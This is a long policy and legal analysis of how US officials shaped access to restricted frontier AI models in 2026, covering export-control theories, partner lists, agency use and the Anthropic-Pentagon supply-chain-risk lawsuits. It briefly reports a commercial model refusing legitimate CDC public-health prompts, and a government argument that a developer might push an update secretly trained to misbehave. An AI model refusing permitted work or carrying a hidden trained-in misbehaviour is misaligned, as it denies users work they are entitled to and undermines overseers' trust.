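Section 744.22 covers a small group of users, mainly the intelligence and reconnaissance arms of foreign armed forces, such as Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. It also covers certain work on military items that supports those bodies. A Canadian engineer at a Seattle software company is not such a user, and Canada is not a listed country.

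The word "diversion" gives Commerce its best chance of reaching her. A GRU officer would not open a Claude account under his own name, but he could buy a stolen one or work through a company in a friendly country. According to Semafor, US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives some factual basis for a foreign military intelligence risk, given what the models could reportedly do.

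But the same officer could steal an account from someone in Ohio. A restriction based on citizenship leaves that route open while shutting out millions of people with no connection to the GRU. Section 744.22 also refers to "specific exports", which is hard to reconcile with a requirement for every foreign person. When Commerce sets the level of control under section 4817, it must consider which countries already face restrictions and who will use the technology. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. This step seems the hardest of the three in Commerce's theory to defend, since it would fail even if a court agreed that remote access was an export.

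### Four people

The table shows how each reading of the law applies to four people, assuming that the engineer in Seattle has a work visa and the employee in Toronto is a Canadian who works for the bank from the earlier examples.

| Person | If any access to the running model is an export | If only a transfer of the model or of controlled information is an export |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | No licence | No licence |
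| Canadian engineer in Seattle | Licence, for a deemed export to Canada | No licence for ordinary use |
| The bank's employee in Toronto | Licence, for an export to Canada | No licence for ordinary use; perhaps one for answers that contain controlled information |
| Foreign national at Anthropic who handles weights | Licence | Licence, if a valid control covers the weights |

The American in Ohio needed no licence under either reading, but she still lost access to Fable on 12 June because Anthropic could not tell her apart from everyone else. GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* reports that parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5.

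If the engineer in Seattle became a permanent resident, she would no longer be a foreign person and the licence requirement would not apply to her, even if her work and prompts stayed the same. For the employee in Toronto, location matters as well as citizenship. The directive covered sending the model abroad, so on Commerce's reading even an American working in Toronto might have needed a licence. Anthropic, however, described the order as one about foreign nationals.

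Commerce has its strongest case against employees who handle weights, because they can obtain the model itself. The 2011 cloud opinion would not protect them. The Export Compliance Training Institute notes that the opinion covered administrators' exposure to customers' content, and that access to other controlled software or technology could still require a licence. But Anthropic may need some of these employees to repair a faulty safeguard. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could bar some of the researchers best able to fix the problem that worries the government, and make it harder for US developers to recruit abroad. Lutnick's second letter exempted employees who handle weights.

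### Other legal routes

Commerce could put advanced models or their weights on its published control list. A listing would apply to every developer whose model met the description, and companies could read it before planning a release. It would give Commerce firmer authority over a foreign employee who handles weights, or over a developer that wanted to send a copy to a data centre abroad. If the old 4E091 entry is only dormant, Commerce might be able to resume enforcing it. But a listing would not settle whether remote access is an export. The encryption software in the 2014 opinion was already on the list, and BIS still found no export when foreigners used it on a US server.

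BIS could act more quickly through 0Y521, a temporary category for items it wants to control before it has settled on a permanent listing. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use it after working out which technical features of a model cause concern. Developers would then know roughly which models were covered, a clear improvement on a private letter. Officials might resist publishing the criteria, though, given that the June order's threshold for cyber capabilities is classified. 0Y521 also has the same weakness on remote access as an ordinary listing.

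The International Emergency Economic Powers Act reaches further than export controls in one respect, because it lets the president restrict transactions as well as exports. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. But the Act requires a declared emergency. The Harvard essay examines one from 2019 that concerns foreign adversaries and information technology, and finds that it was designed for imports. Canada would also be hard to classify as a foreign adversary.

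The Act also bars the president from restricting "informational materials", such as publications and films. A customer that sued over the June directive argues that this bar protects Fable. The Harvard essay describes the bar as a limit that the EAR lack, but Commerce may not use section 4817 to control technology described in the part of the Act that contains the bar. Commerce may therefore face the same objection under the statute it chose, at least if a court accepts that a model's answers resemble publications.

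A narrower power in the 2018 Act fits the stated danger better. It covers what Americans do to support foreign military intelligence services, and the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote it into its rules in 2021. The 2009 cloud opinion had already explained that a similar rule on missiles and on chemical and biological weapons could apply to a service even when the provider exported nothing, as long as the provider knew what it was assisting. Commerce could use the 2021 rule against a developer that knowingly served the GRU without proving that a prompt releases a model, but it would have much more trouble using the rule against the engineer in Seattle.

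## Who chooses the trusted partners in practice?

Anthropic chose its own partners for Mythos Preview in early April. Within weeks, the White House opposed its plan to add more. Officials have influenced several partner lists since then, although no public text gives them the power to approve one. Much of the evidence of this influence comes from anonymous sources, so it is often hard to tell whether officials approved a list, commented on it or only received a copy.

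### The White House's objection in April

Anthropic wanted to admit roughly 70 more organisations, which would have more than doubled the number with access to Mythos. Officials objected on two grounds, according to Security Boulevard. The first was misuse, a concern that the April breach reinforced. In late March Anthropic had also accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. That leak did not involve Mythos, but it gave officials another reason to doubt the company's security.

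The second ground was computing capacity. Government users already relied on Mythos for security work, and officials feared that it would run more slowly if Anthropic admitted more users before it had enough computing power. Anthropic had arranged for more capacity, but not all of it was in place. The White House was partly protecting the government's interests as a customer. Customers can ask for guaranteed capacity in a contract, but they do not normally decide whom else their supplier serves.

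Security Boulevard mentions no legal power behind the objection, which held back the expansion only briefly. In June, Anthropic added about twice as many organisations as it had proposed in April. It had consulted the government first, so the objection may have affected how Anthropic chose new members more than how many it admitted.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

The White House went further with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, asking for limits before the model launched. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request* cites a Politico report that OpenAI had not planned to restrict the model until the White House asked.

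Two White House offices made the request, one responsible for science and technology policy and the other led by the National Cyber Director. They wanted OpenAI to start with a small set of government-approved partners, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June Altman also spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Lutnick had signed the June directive against Anthropic 12 days earlier, and Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were still offline.

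The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) and an Associated Press story in AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), both report that the government had approved their participation. Sharing a list would only tell officials who had the model, while requiring their approval would also let them remove a company.

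Altman's complaint suggests that officials had to approve the partners. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but, as TechCentral quotes him, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer. The company did not name the partners, and outsiders do not know whether officials rejected anyone.

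OpenAI also gave a safety reason for releasing the model in phases. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, was below the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI said that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. This caution was probably not the main reason for the 20-company limit, since Altman said on X that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

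The company said the arrangement should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limit as the best way to reach a wider release within weeks, while working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI announced the launch date that night, and Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that the company expanded the preview globally in the meantime. All three versions became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

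### Who was deciding in July?

Eight days later, CNBC published *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, in which two anonymous people described a lasting change. One said the government would have to explicitly approve the list for each future release to partners. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases and that any meetings or testing are voluntary.

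The next day, Constantin (2026) reported as settled in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists now required government approval. Her article relies on CNBC, so it is not independent confirmation.

The two accounts can be reconciled. An official can decline to "approve" a release but still tell the developer which customers would worry the government. If the developer then drops those customers, the White House can say that the company decided, and the company's staff can say that officials dictated the list.

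The developers' later rules only partly support what CNBC's sources said. Anthropic's rules describe a joint review with the government only for Specialized Access, while OpenAI's rules let OpenAI decide who is admitted to Daybreak. Officials may still comment privately on other applicants, but the companies' rules do not require the government to sign off on every user.

### What Gold Eagle does

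CNBC also reported that Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House had launched three days earlier, would have officials decide which companies could access new models. That claim came from one anonymous person, and the public descriptions of Gold Eagle do not support it.

Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws and coordinates the repairs. The June order required it, in a separate section from the voluntary model reviews. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Department set it up with open-source groups and infrastructure companies, which the White House declined to name. An official quoted in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) said Gold Eagle should keep teams from duplicating scans and fixes, and check that reported flaws are real. Engineers from industry and government then decide which flaws to fix first.

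Suppose the bank's analyst finds a flaw in an encryption library that thousands of companies use. The bank could report the flaw to Gold Eagle without anyone having to decide whether the bank deserved access to Mythos. Engineers at Gold Eagle would confirm the flaw, look for earlier reports and work with the library's maintainers on a repair.

National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* describes participation as voluntary and concludes that the clearinghouse does not change the order's model review process. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the clearinghouse cannot order companies to fix flaws and that, at its launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day.

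Gold Eagle could still affect who gets a model. If its engineers ask one company to scan a piece of software on everyone's behalf, that company has a good reason to request the strongest model available, and a developer would probably take the request seriously. The order separately directs CISA to help infrastructure operators obtain covered models where appropriate. Officials could recommend the bank through either route, but Anthropic would not have to accept it.

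### How does a firm join the list?

By September, many companies wanted to become trusted partners, but few knew how to do so. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America and reports confusion about the programme. Officials have published no criteria for choosing partners.

The bank could apply to Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes, whose entry requirements are public. It could also approach the Treasury, which helped to design the framework and already deals with banks. But if it did not get in, it might not learn whether a developer had left it out, an official had objected, or nobody had considered it. It would need to know the reason to choose the right response, such as improving its security to satisfy a developer or answering an official's worry about a foreign shareholder.

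Large firms have an advantage here. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the framework are large, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview. A developer that knows the rules can prepare its model and its proposed partners to fit them, while smaller rivals have to guess or hire someone who used to work in the White House.

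### Astra and Argon

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September was the first major test of the process since the administration completed its framework. Altman said the company submitted the model for review, which is good evidence that officials saw it but does not establish who chose the partners that got its most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI could have picked them through Daybreak and told officials afterwards, or OpenAI and officials could have agreed on the list in advance, as they reportedly did for GPT-5.6.

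The choice of partners for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September, looks more like the company's own. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that the model went first to selected cybersecurity partners. Google's Fairwind Program vets the organisations and limits access to approved teams, which may not share or resell it. Paid API customers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan were to get access next, but Google had set no date for a public release.

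Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* names governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the defenders who should get early access. These groups fit the order's aim of protecting critical infrastructure, so Google and the administration may simply want similar partners. In July, Google had already limited a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners. Google DeepMind (2026) presented this restriction as its own approach to a technology that can help attackers as well as defenders. Google had not published its selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026), so applicants had little guidance, as with the government's list.

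| Model and date | Who chose the first users | Known or reported part played by officials |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Opposed adding about 70 organisations |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI and officials; the division between them is unclear | Asked for the limit; reportedly approved about 20 companies |
| Mythos 5, restored 26 June | Commerce named more than 100 institutions; who proposed them is unclear | Exempted them from the licence requirement |
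| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | OpenAI, perhaps with officials | Received the model for review, according to Altman |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Google, through Fairwind | None confirmed |
| Recent Mythos models, Specialized Access, from 6 October | Anthropic, with the government | Take part in reviewing each application |

Officials had the most control when Commerce required a licence. They had nearly as much control in the case of GPT-5.6, even though Commerce didn't require one.

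### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump set up Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate the government's work on AI. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a Defense Department under secretary; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

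Carter (2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. They may belong to the force without leading it. Bessent's membership would matter because the Treasury is one of the departments in charge of the framework.

The force deals with both infrastructure providers and AI companies, so it is a natural place to discuss partner lists, but Trump's announcement gave it no stated authority over the lists. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, but the June order has the NSA's director decide which models are covered. The request to OpenAI came from the office of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whom the order makes only an adviser on the framework. A developer that wanted a final answer on one customer would know that Clayton was the most senior official on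 AI policy, but not whether his answer would bind the other officials.

Clayton seems comfortable with a loose arrangement for now. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reports that he expects oversight to develop through discussion, as it did when banks worked out risk models with their regulators. The comparison supports working with industry, but banking regulators get their powers from Congress, and a bank can usually find out which regulator made a decision.

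### Can a developer refuse?

The June order allows a developer to ignore a request about its partners. Whether the developer can do so without harming itself depends mainly on the government's other powers.

Procurement is a less visible way to press developers into taking part in model reviews. Tillipman, who writes on government contracts, observes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) that the government is the largest buyer, writes the rules and controls entry to the federal market. An agency choosing between two AI coding tools might give extra points to a developer that had taken part in the reviews. The developer that stayed out would lose the contract without breaking any rule. Once most bidders took part, the agency could make participation a minimum condition. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, similarly began as guidance to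 agencies, became a practical requirement for selling to them, and later entered statute.

A developer can also face this pressure without a federal contract of its own. A software company that builds Claude into a product for an agency may have to pass the agency's conditions on to Anthropic. The major developers had also all seen the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute.

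Tillipman's argument explains pressure to submit a model for testing better than pressure over the choice of partners. An agency has an obvious interest in whether a product it buys is safe. It has much less reason to care whether the developer also serves a particular bank, and a contract term about that would be harder to justify. But the framework covers both testing and partner selection, so an agency that rewarded participation in general could end up rewarding cooperation on partners too.

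Export controls are the blunter threat, and Kessler, who heads BIS, reminded developers of that threat in July. Even if Commerce's legal case is weak, a developer could lose a product launch long before a court ruled. The Center for American Progress calls the June directive an implicit threat to every future frontier model.

The threat explains only part of OpenAI's behaviour. Axios's source said the company had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the directive, so what happened to Anthropic was not the only reason OpenAI showed officials the model. The directive better explains why OpenAI then accepted limits it had not expected and did not like.

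Companies also had their own reasons to cooperate. Altman praised the June order for getting "the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. Tillipman notes that companies that take part could help write the framework's terms, and that a working voluntary system is the best argument against a compulsory one. A developer that has been through the reviews can cite them to reassure nervous customers. OpenAI may also have decided that two weeks with only 20 customers was worth accepting for a launch that officials would not disrupt.

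US courts have had to separate pressure from persuasion in other disputes. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered whether a New York regulator had coerced insurers into cutting ties with a gun-rights group. Courts in such cases ask, among other things, whether the official has power over the company, whether she mentions consequences, and how the company understands her. *Vullo* concerned free speech and would not decide a dispute over GPT-5.6, but the same questions help separate pressure from persuasion here.

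The two White House offices had no licensing power over OpenAI, but Lutnick, who joined the discussion, had just used his own licensing power against OpenAI's main rival. Axios does not report that he threatened Altman, and OpenAI consistently called the limit a request. The limit was formally a request, but OpenAI had good reason to doubt that it could safely refuse.

Outsiders could be more confident that cooperation was voluntary if a developer admitted a customer over officials' objections and suffered no retaliation. The White House could also promise in writing that a developer's refusal would not affect export decisions or federal contracts. If it intends to give orders instead, it should name the legal power behind each one so that a developer can challenge that basis.

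### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them, and that these powers together amount to a licensing system. This was literally true for Anthropic in June, because Commerce required a licence. But no known rule would have made it illegal for OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 on 26 June without the administration's approval.

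An ordinary licensing system would have protected developers better in one respect, because applicants can usually read the requirements and appeal against a refusal. The Foundation for American Innovation complained on the day of the preview that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. The large developers that have since seen the framework may now know.

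### Favouritism and security

Secret selection makes favouritism easy to hide. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines a president who delays one company's model while clearing one from a competitor his family has invested in. The think tank offers no evidence that either has happened. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

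Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bipartisan AI bill, objected in AsiaOne's report that the administration was deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, called the move a "power grab" and worried that a few people would control a powerful means of expression without public accountability.

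Developers can also favour some customers over others, but a customer refused by one developer can try another. Officials could in principle keep a customer off every American developer's list at once.

The argument for letting officials choose is that the government knows things about applicants that a developer does not. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign state has infiltrated a telecommunications company or is targeting a particular type of control system at power stations. The agency may be unable to share this with Anthropic, but it could object to the telecommunications company and recommend power station operators that use that control system. Officials can also see applications to different developers, so they could notice if the same suspicious organisation had applied to all of them.

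This argument is strongest for Mythos and the other models that developers offer with relaxed cyber safeguards. It is weaker for GPT-5.6, a general-purpose product that OpenAI previewed to about 20 companies and sold to everyone 13 days later. The delay may have given some defenders a head start, but it kept many more waiting.

Competition from abroad also limits what a partner list can achieve. On 17 July, the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. CNBC said the model had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 in performance, though that does not prove it can match them at hacking. US officials cannot choose Moonshot's customers, and David Sacks warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules.

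Officials could keep most of the security benefit with less secrecy. They could publish the criteria for partners while keeping intelligence about particular applicants classified, and name the office that applies the criteria so that rejected applicants know whom to ask. They could also give those applicants at least a general reason and let an inspector outside the White House read the full file.

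## Which US agencies may use a restricted model?

US agencies want restricted models for their own work, as well as a say in who else gets them. Testing a model and using it need different legal support. For example, an NSA engineer would be testing Mythos if she asked it to break into a simulated network so that she could report how capable it is, while a colleague who asked it to find flaws in a network the agency defends would be using it. Testing mainly requires the developer's consent. Use also requires a mission that covers the work, a contract, and approval to run the model on government systems.

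### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, has access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's major new models before and after release under agreements the companies signed in August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. The published terms do not specify how many days before release that access begins.

The agreements also did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer, according to the Congressional Research Service. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has a statutory job of developing measurements and standards. That gives it a reason to test models but no power to demand them, and nothing in the published terms lets it delay a release. Access for testing does not entitle the rest of the Commerce Department to use the model in its daily work.

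Taking part may still harm a developer's interests. Commerce's export control chief pointed to CAISI when Congress asked about the analysis behind the June directive, but nobody outside the department knows whether CAISI relied on tests that Anthropic had allowed under its agreement. If it did, Anthropic helped justify the restrictions on its own models.

The NSA's testing role comes from the voluntary reviews in the June order. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed three days later, gave the agency further duties. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. Through its AI Security Center, the NSA was also to help "willing" companies protect their models, for example by sharing threat intelligence, running joint attack exercises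 and helping to vet staff.

### What operational use requires

Congress gives each agency its tasks and its money, and access to a powerful model adds to neither. NASA can use Mythos to look for flaws in its own flight software, but not to break into a foreign telephone network. The NSA can justify a wider range of uses than almost any other agency, because its missions include foreign intelligence and the protection of national security systems, which are the computers used for purposes such as intelligence, weapons and military command.

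The agency then needs a contract, though often not one with the developer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how this worked for Anthropic. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, the version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Defence contractors also sell the government products that include Claude. In July 2025 the department's AI office signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years, and a month later the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, arranged to offer Claude to all three branches. Yet Harris and Cho found only one contract with Anthropic in the public spending database, an $18,960 award from the State Department. Spending records would therefore be of very little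 help in tracing agencies' use of Mythos.

Security approval takes longer. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, Claude received the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. These approvals do not automatically carry over to a new model. The Defense Department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, so Mythos would need its own evaluation by them.

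Finally, the agency must accept the developer's terms and safeguards. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. A health agency might want one of the Mythos configurations without biology safeguards because a filter meant for the public can block questions that an epidemiologist has to ask.

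A developer's terms can also limit what an agency does with a model. OpenAI's terms for government users of its cyber programme forbid offensive operations. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed both offensive operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it kept two other prohibitions, which led to the most serious dispute so far over who sets the conditions of use.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

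In autumn 2025 the Defense Department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic objected to the two uses for different reasons. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency may lawfully buy location records from a data broker, and a model could use them to piece together the movements of a whole city, whereas a person could read only a few of the records. Anthropic also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, it did not think Claude could yet choose and attack targets reliably enough to do so safely without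 human control, given the harm a mistake would do.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the department's position to all contracts for AI services, ordering that each include "any lawful use" language. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he might designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

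Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department that already relied on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

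That last sentence could have prevented Project Glasswing, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Pentagon and were among the launch partners for Mythos Preview in April. But a court had blocked Hegseth's order by then.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The department formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two procurement laws. Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court, and it filed both suits on 9 March.

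| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Which court heard the challenge | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
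| Ruling | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the ban and the section 3252 designation on 26 March and made her order permanent in August. She found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, that officials had retaliated against it for public criticism, and that they had given it no chance to respond first. The government's only rationale was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote "I think we are very close here", which seems inconsistent with believing that the company was a saboteur.

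The government's technical argument also changed during the lawsuit. At first Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed, without being contradicted, that it cannot access a model once the department has deployed it, and cannot see the department's prompts. The government then argued that Anthropic might deliver an update that it had secretly trained to misbehave.

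This second argument did much better in Washington. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority understood "manipulate" to cover the way Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Section 4713 applies to "any person", and the majority took it to depend on what a supplier does to a product, not on its motives. They also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced a contract term it disliked.

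Congress wrote two different definitions, so the courts disagreed less about them than the results suggest. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the Washington majority as having "no quarrel" with the California conclusions and no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". The courts did disagree about why officials acted: Lin concluded that they were punishing Anthropic for speaking out, while the majority saw a contract dispute and no retaliation. Lin's conclusion fits the February posts better, since they attack Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology" at length. But the department had tolerated Amodei's essays for years and acted only when he turned down its terms, so the contract plainly mattered as well.

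I find it harder to accept

 the breadth of the majority's reading, since nearly every restricted model has trained refusals and would fit the same definition. An agency head would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the Washington court did not examine those findings very strictly.

Both cases may still be open. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic asked the Washington court on 13 October to reconsider its ruling, arguing that it turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The petition was still pending on 18 November, when the government opposed it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In California, the government appealed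 against the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court had ruled. There is no known appeal against the August judgment.

For now, the rulings leave agencies in different positions:

| Agencies | What they did after the February ban | Where they stand |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days | May exclude Claude, and may bar contractors from using it in their work for the department |
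| Treasury, State, Homeland Security, Energy, GSA, the personnel office, the nuclear regulator and the housing finance agency | Ended their use of Claude | May use Claude again; Lin held their orders unlawful |
| Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, the securities regulator and NASA | Took steps that Lin considered interim | May use Claude; Lin's constitutional rulings cover them too |

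No US agency has to buy Claude. Judge Lin wrote that the Defense Department is free to choose its vendors, and her order lets agencies end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### Who should set the limits?

The government defends "any lawful use" by arguing that Congress, the courts and the chain of command already decide what the military may do, and that a company adding its own prohibitions answers to none of them. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael gave the most persuasive example when he said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. An officer facing incoming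 missiles cannot wait for a company's approval.

Anthropic argues that it knows best what its product can do safely, and that an agency that dislikes its terms can buy from another company. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei distinguishing "high-level usage areas" from operational decisions, which he accepts belong to the military. He had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. By May, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other companies, including xAI and Google, on its classified systems.

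Both sides probably exaggerated what the two exceptions would achieve. Anthropic could not technically enforce them or see what the department did with Claude, so it would have depended on officials to report their own breaches. The department had worked under the same prohibitions for a long time without recording any supply-chain concern. Anthropic's argument about reliability is the more convincing of its two, because a weapon can be legal and still not work. The surveillance exception would require a contract to do more, because a company would be filling a gap that Congress has left open.

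### What Memorandum 11 directs

In his June memorandum, Trump adopted much of the Pentagon's position as policy for the military, the intelligence agencies and others that do national security work. He directed them to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay", and to buy from several vendors to avoid depending on one.

Its most demanding clause requires agencies to ensure, through contracts "or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which their people depend, disable or degrade it, or change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Anthropic can promise by contract not to switch Mythos off, but it will still be able to do so while the model runs on its servers. An agency that took the wording literally would want the model on a system it controlled. It would also have to reject the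 developers' usual right to end a customer's access at their discretion.

Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to these policies. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* interprets this as targeting companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. But the memorandum never uses the phrase "any lawful use", so a company could argue that a limit it disclosed and agreed in advance does not break the policy. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year, including for testing and critical missions, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

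The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which does not resolve Anthropic's worry about lawful mass surveillance. It called for an updated directive on autonomous weapons, a governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex, all by 3 September. Outsiders will not be able to tell from the public text whether the annex changes any of these rules.

### Mythos in government

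Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it, and later gave some government partners access. The district court in California cites news reports from around April that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying the model. The reports also said that the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how civilian agencies manage their technology, was setting up protocols so those agencies could start using it. The judgment relies on the press for all of this, and no public text of the protocols has been found.

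NASA's use is fairly easy to explain. The agency cut off at least some of Anthropic's services after the February ban, and the March injunction lifted that ban. The NSA's use is harder to explain because the agency belongs to the Defense Department, whose chief information officer on 5 March ordered all components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The NSA could have kept using an existing service until about 1 September, but that does not obviously explain why it would install a new one. Officials may have granted an exception or treated the work as testing. Anthropic also told the court that it had committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers, so there may have been no purchase to prohibit.

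Parts of the NSA were still using Anthropic's models in June, when they lost access to Mythos 5 because of the Commerce Department's directive. A week earlier, Trump had told agencies to make sure no company could cut off their AI. In August, Lin wrote that the government was "even now" discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive areas. Whether the NSA still runs the model is not public.

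### Access for states, hospitals and utilities

Section 2 of the June order covers defenders who have less money and expertise than the NSA. It gave CISA until 2 July to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, "facilitate access" to cybersecurity tools. In the Federal Register text, these tools include covered frontier models "where appropriate", and the intended users are agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

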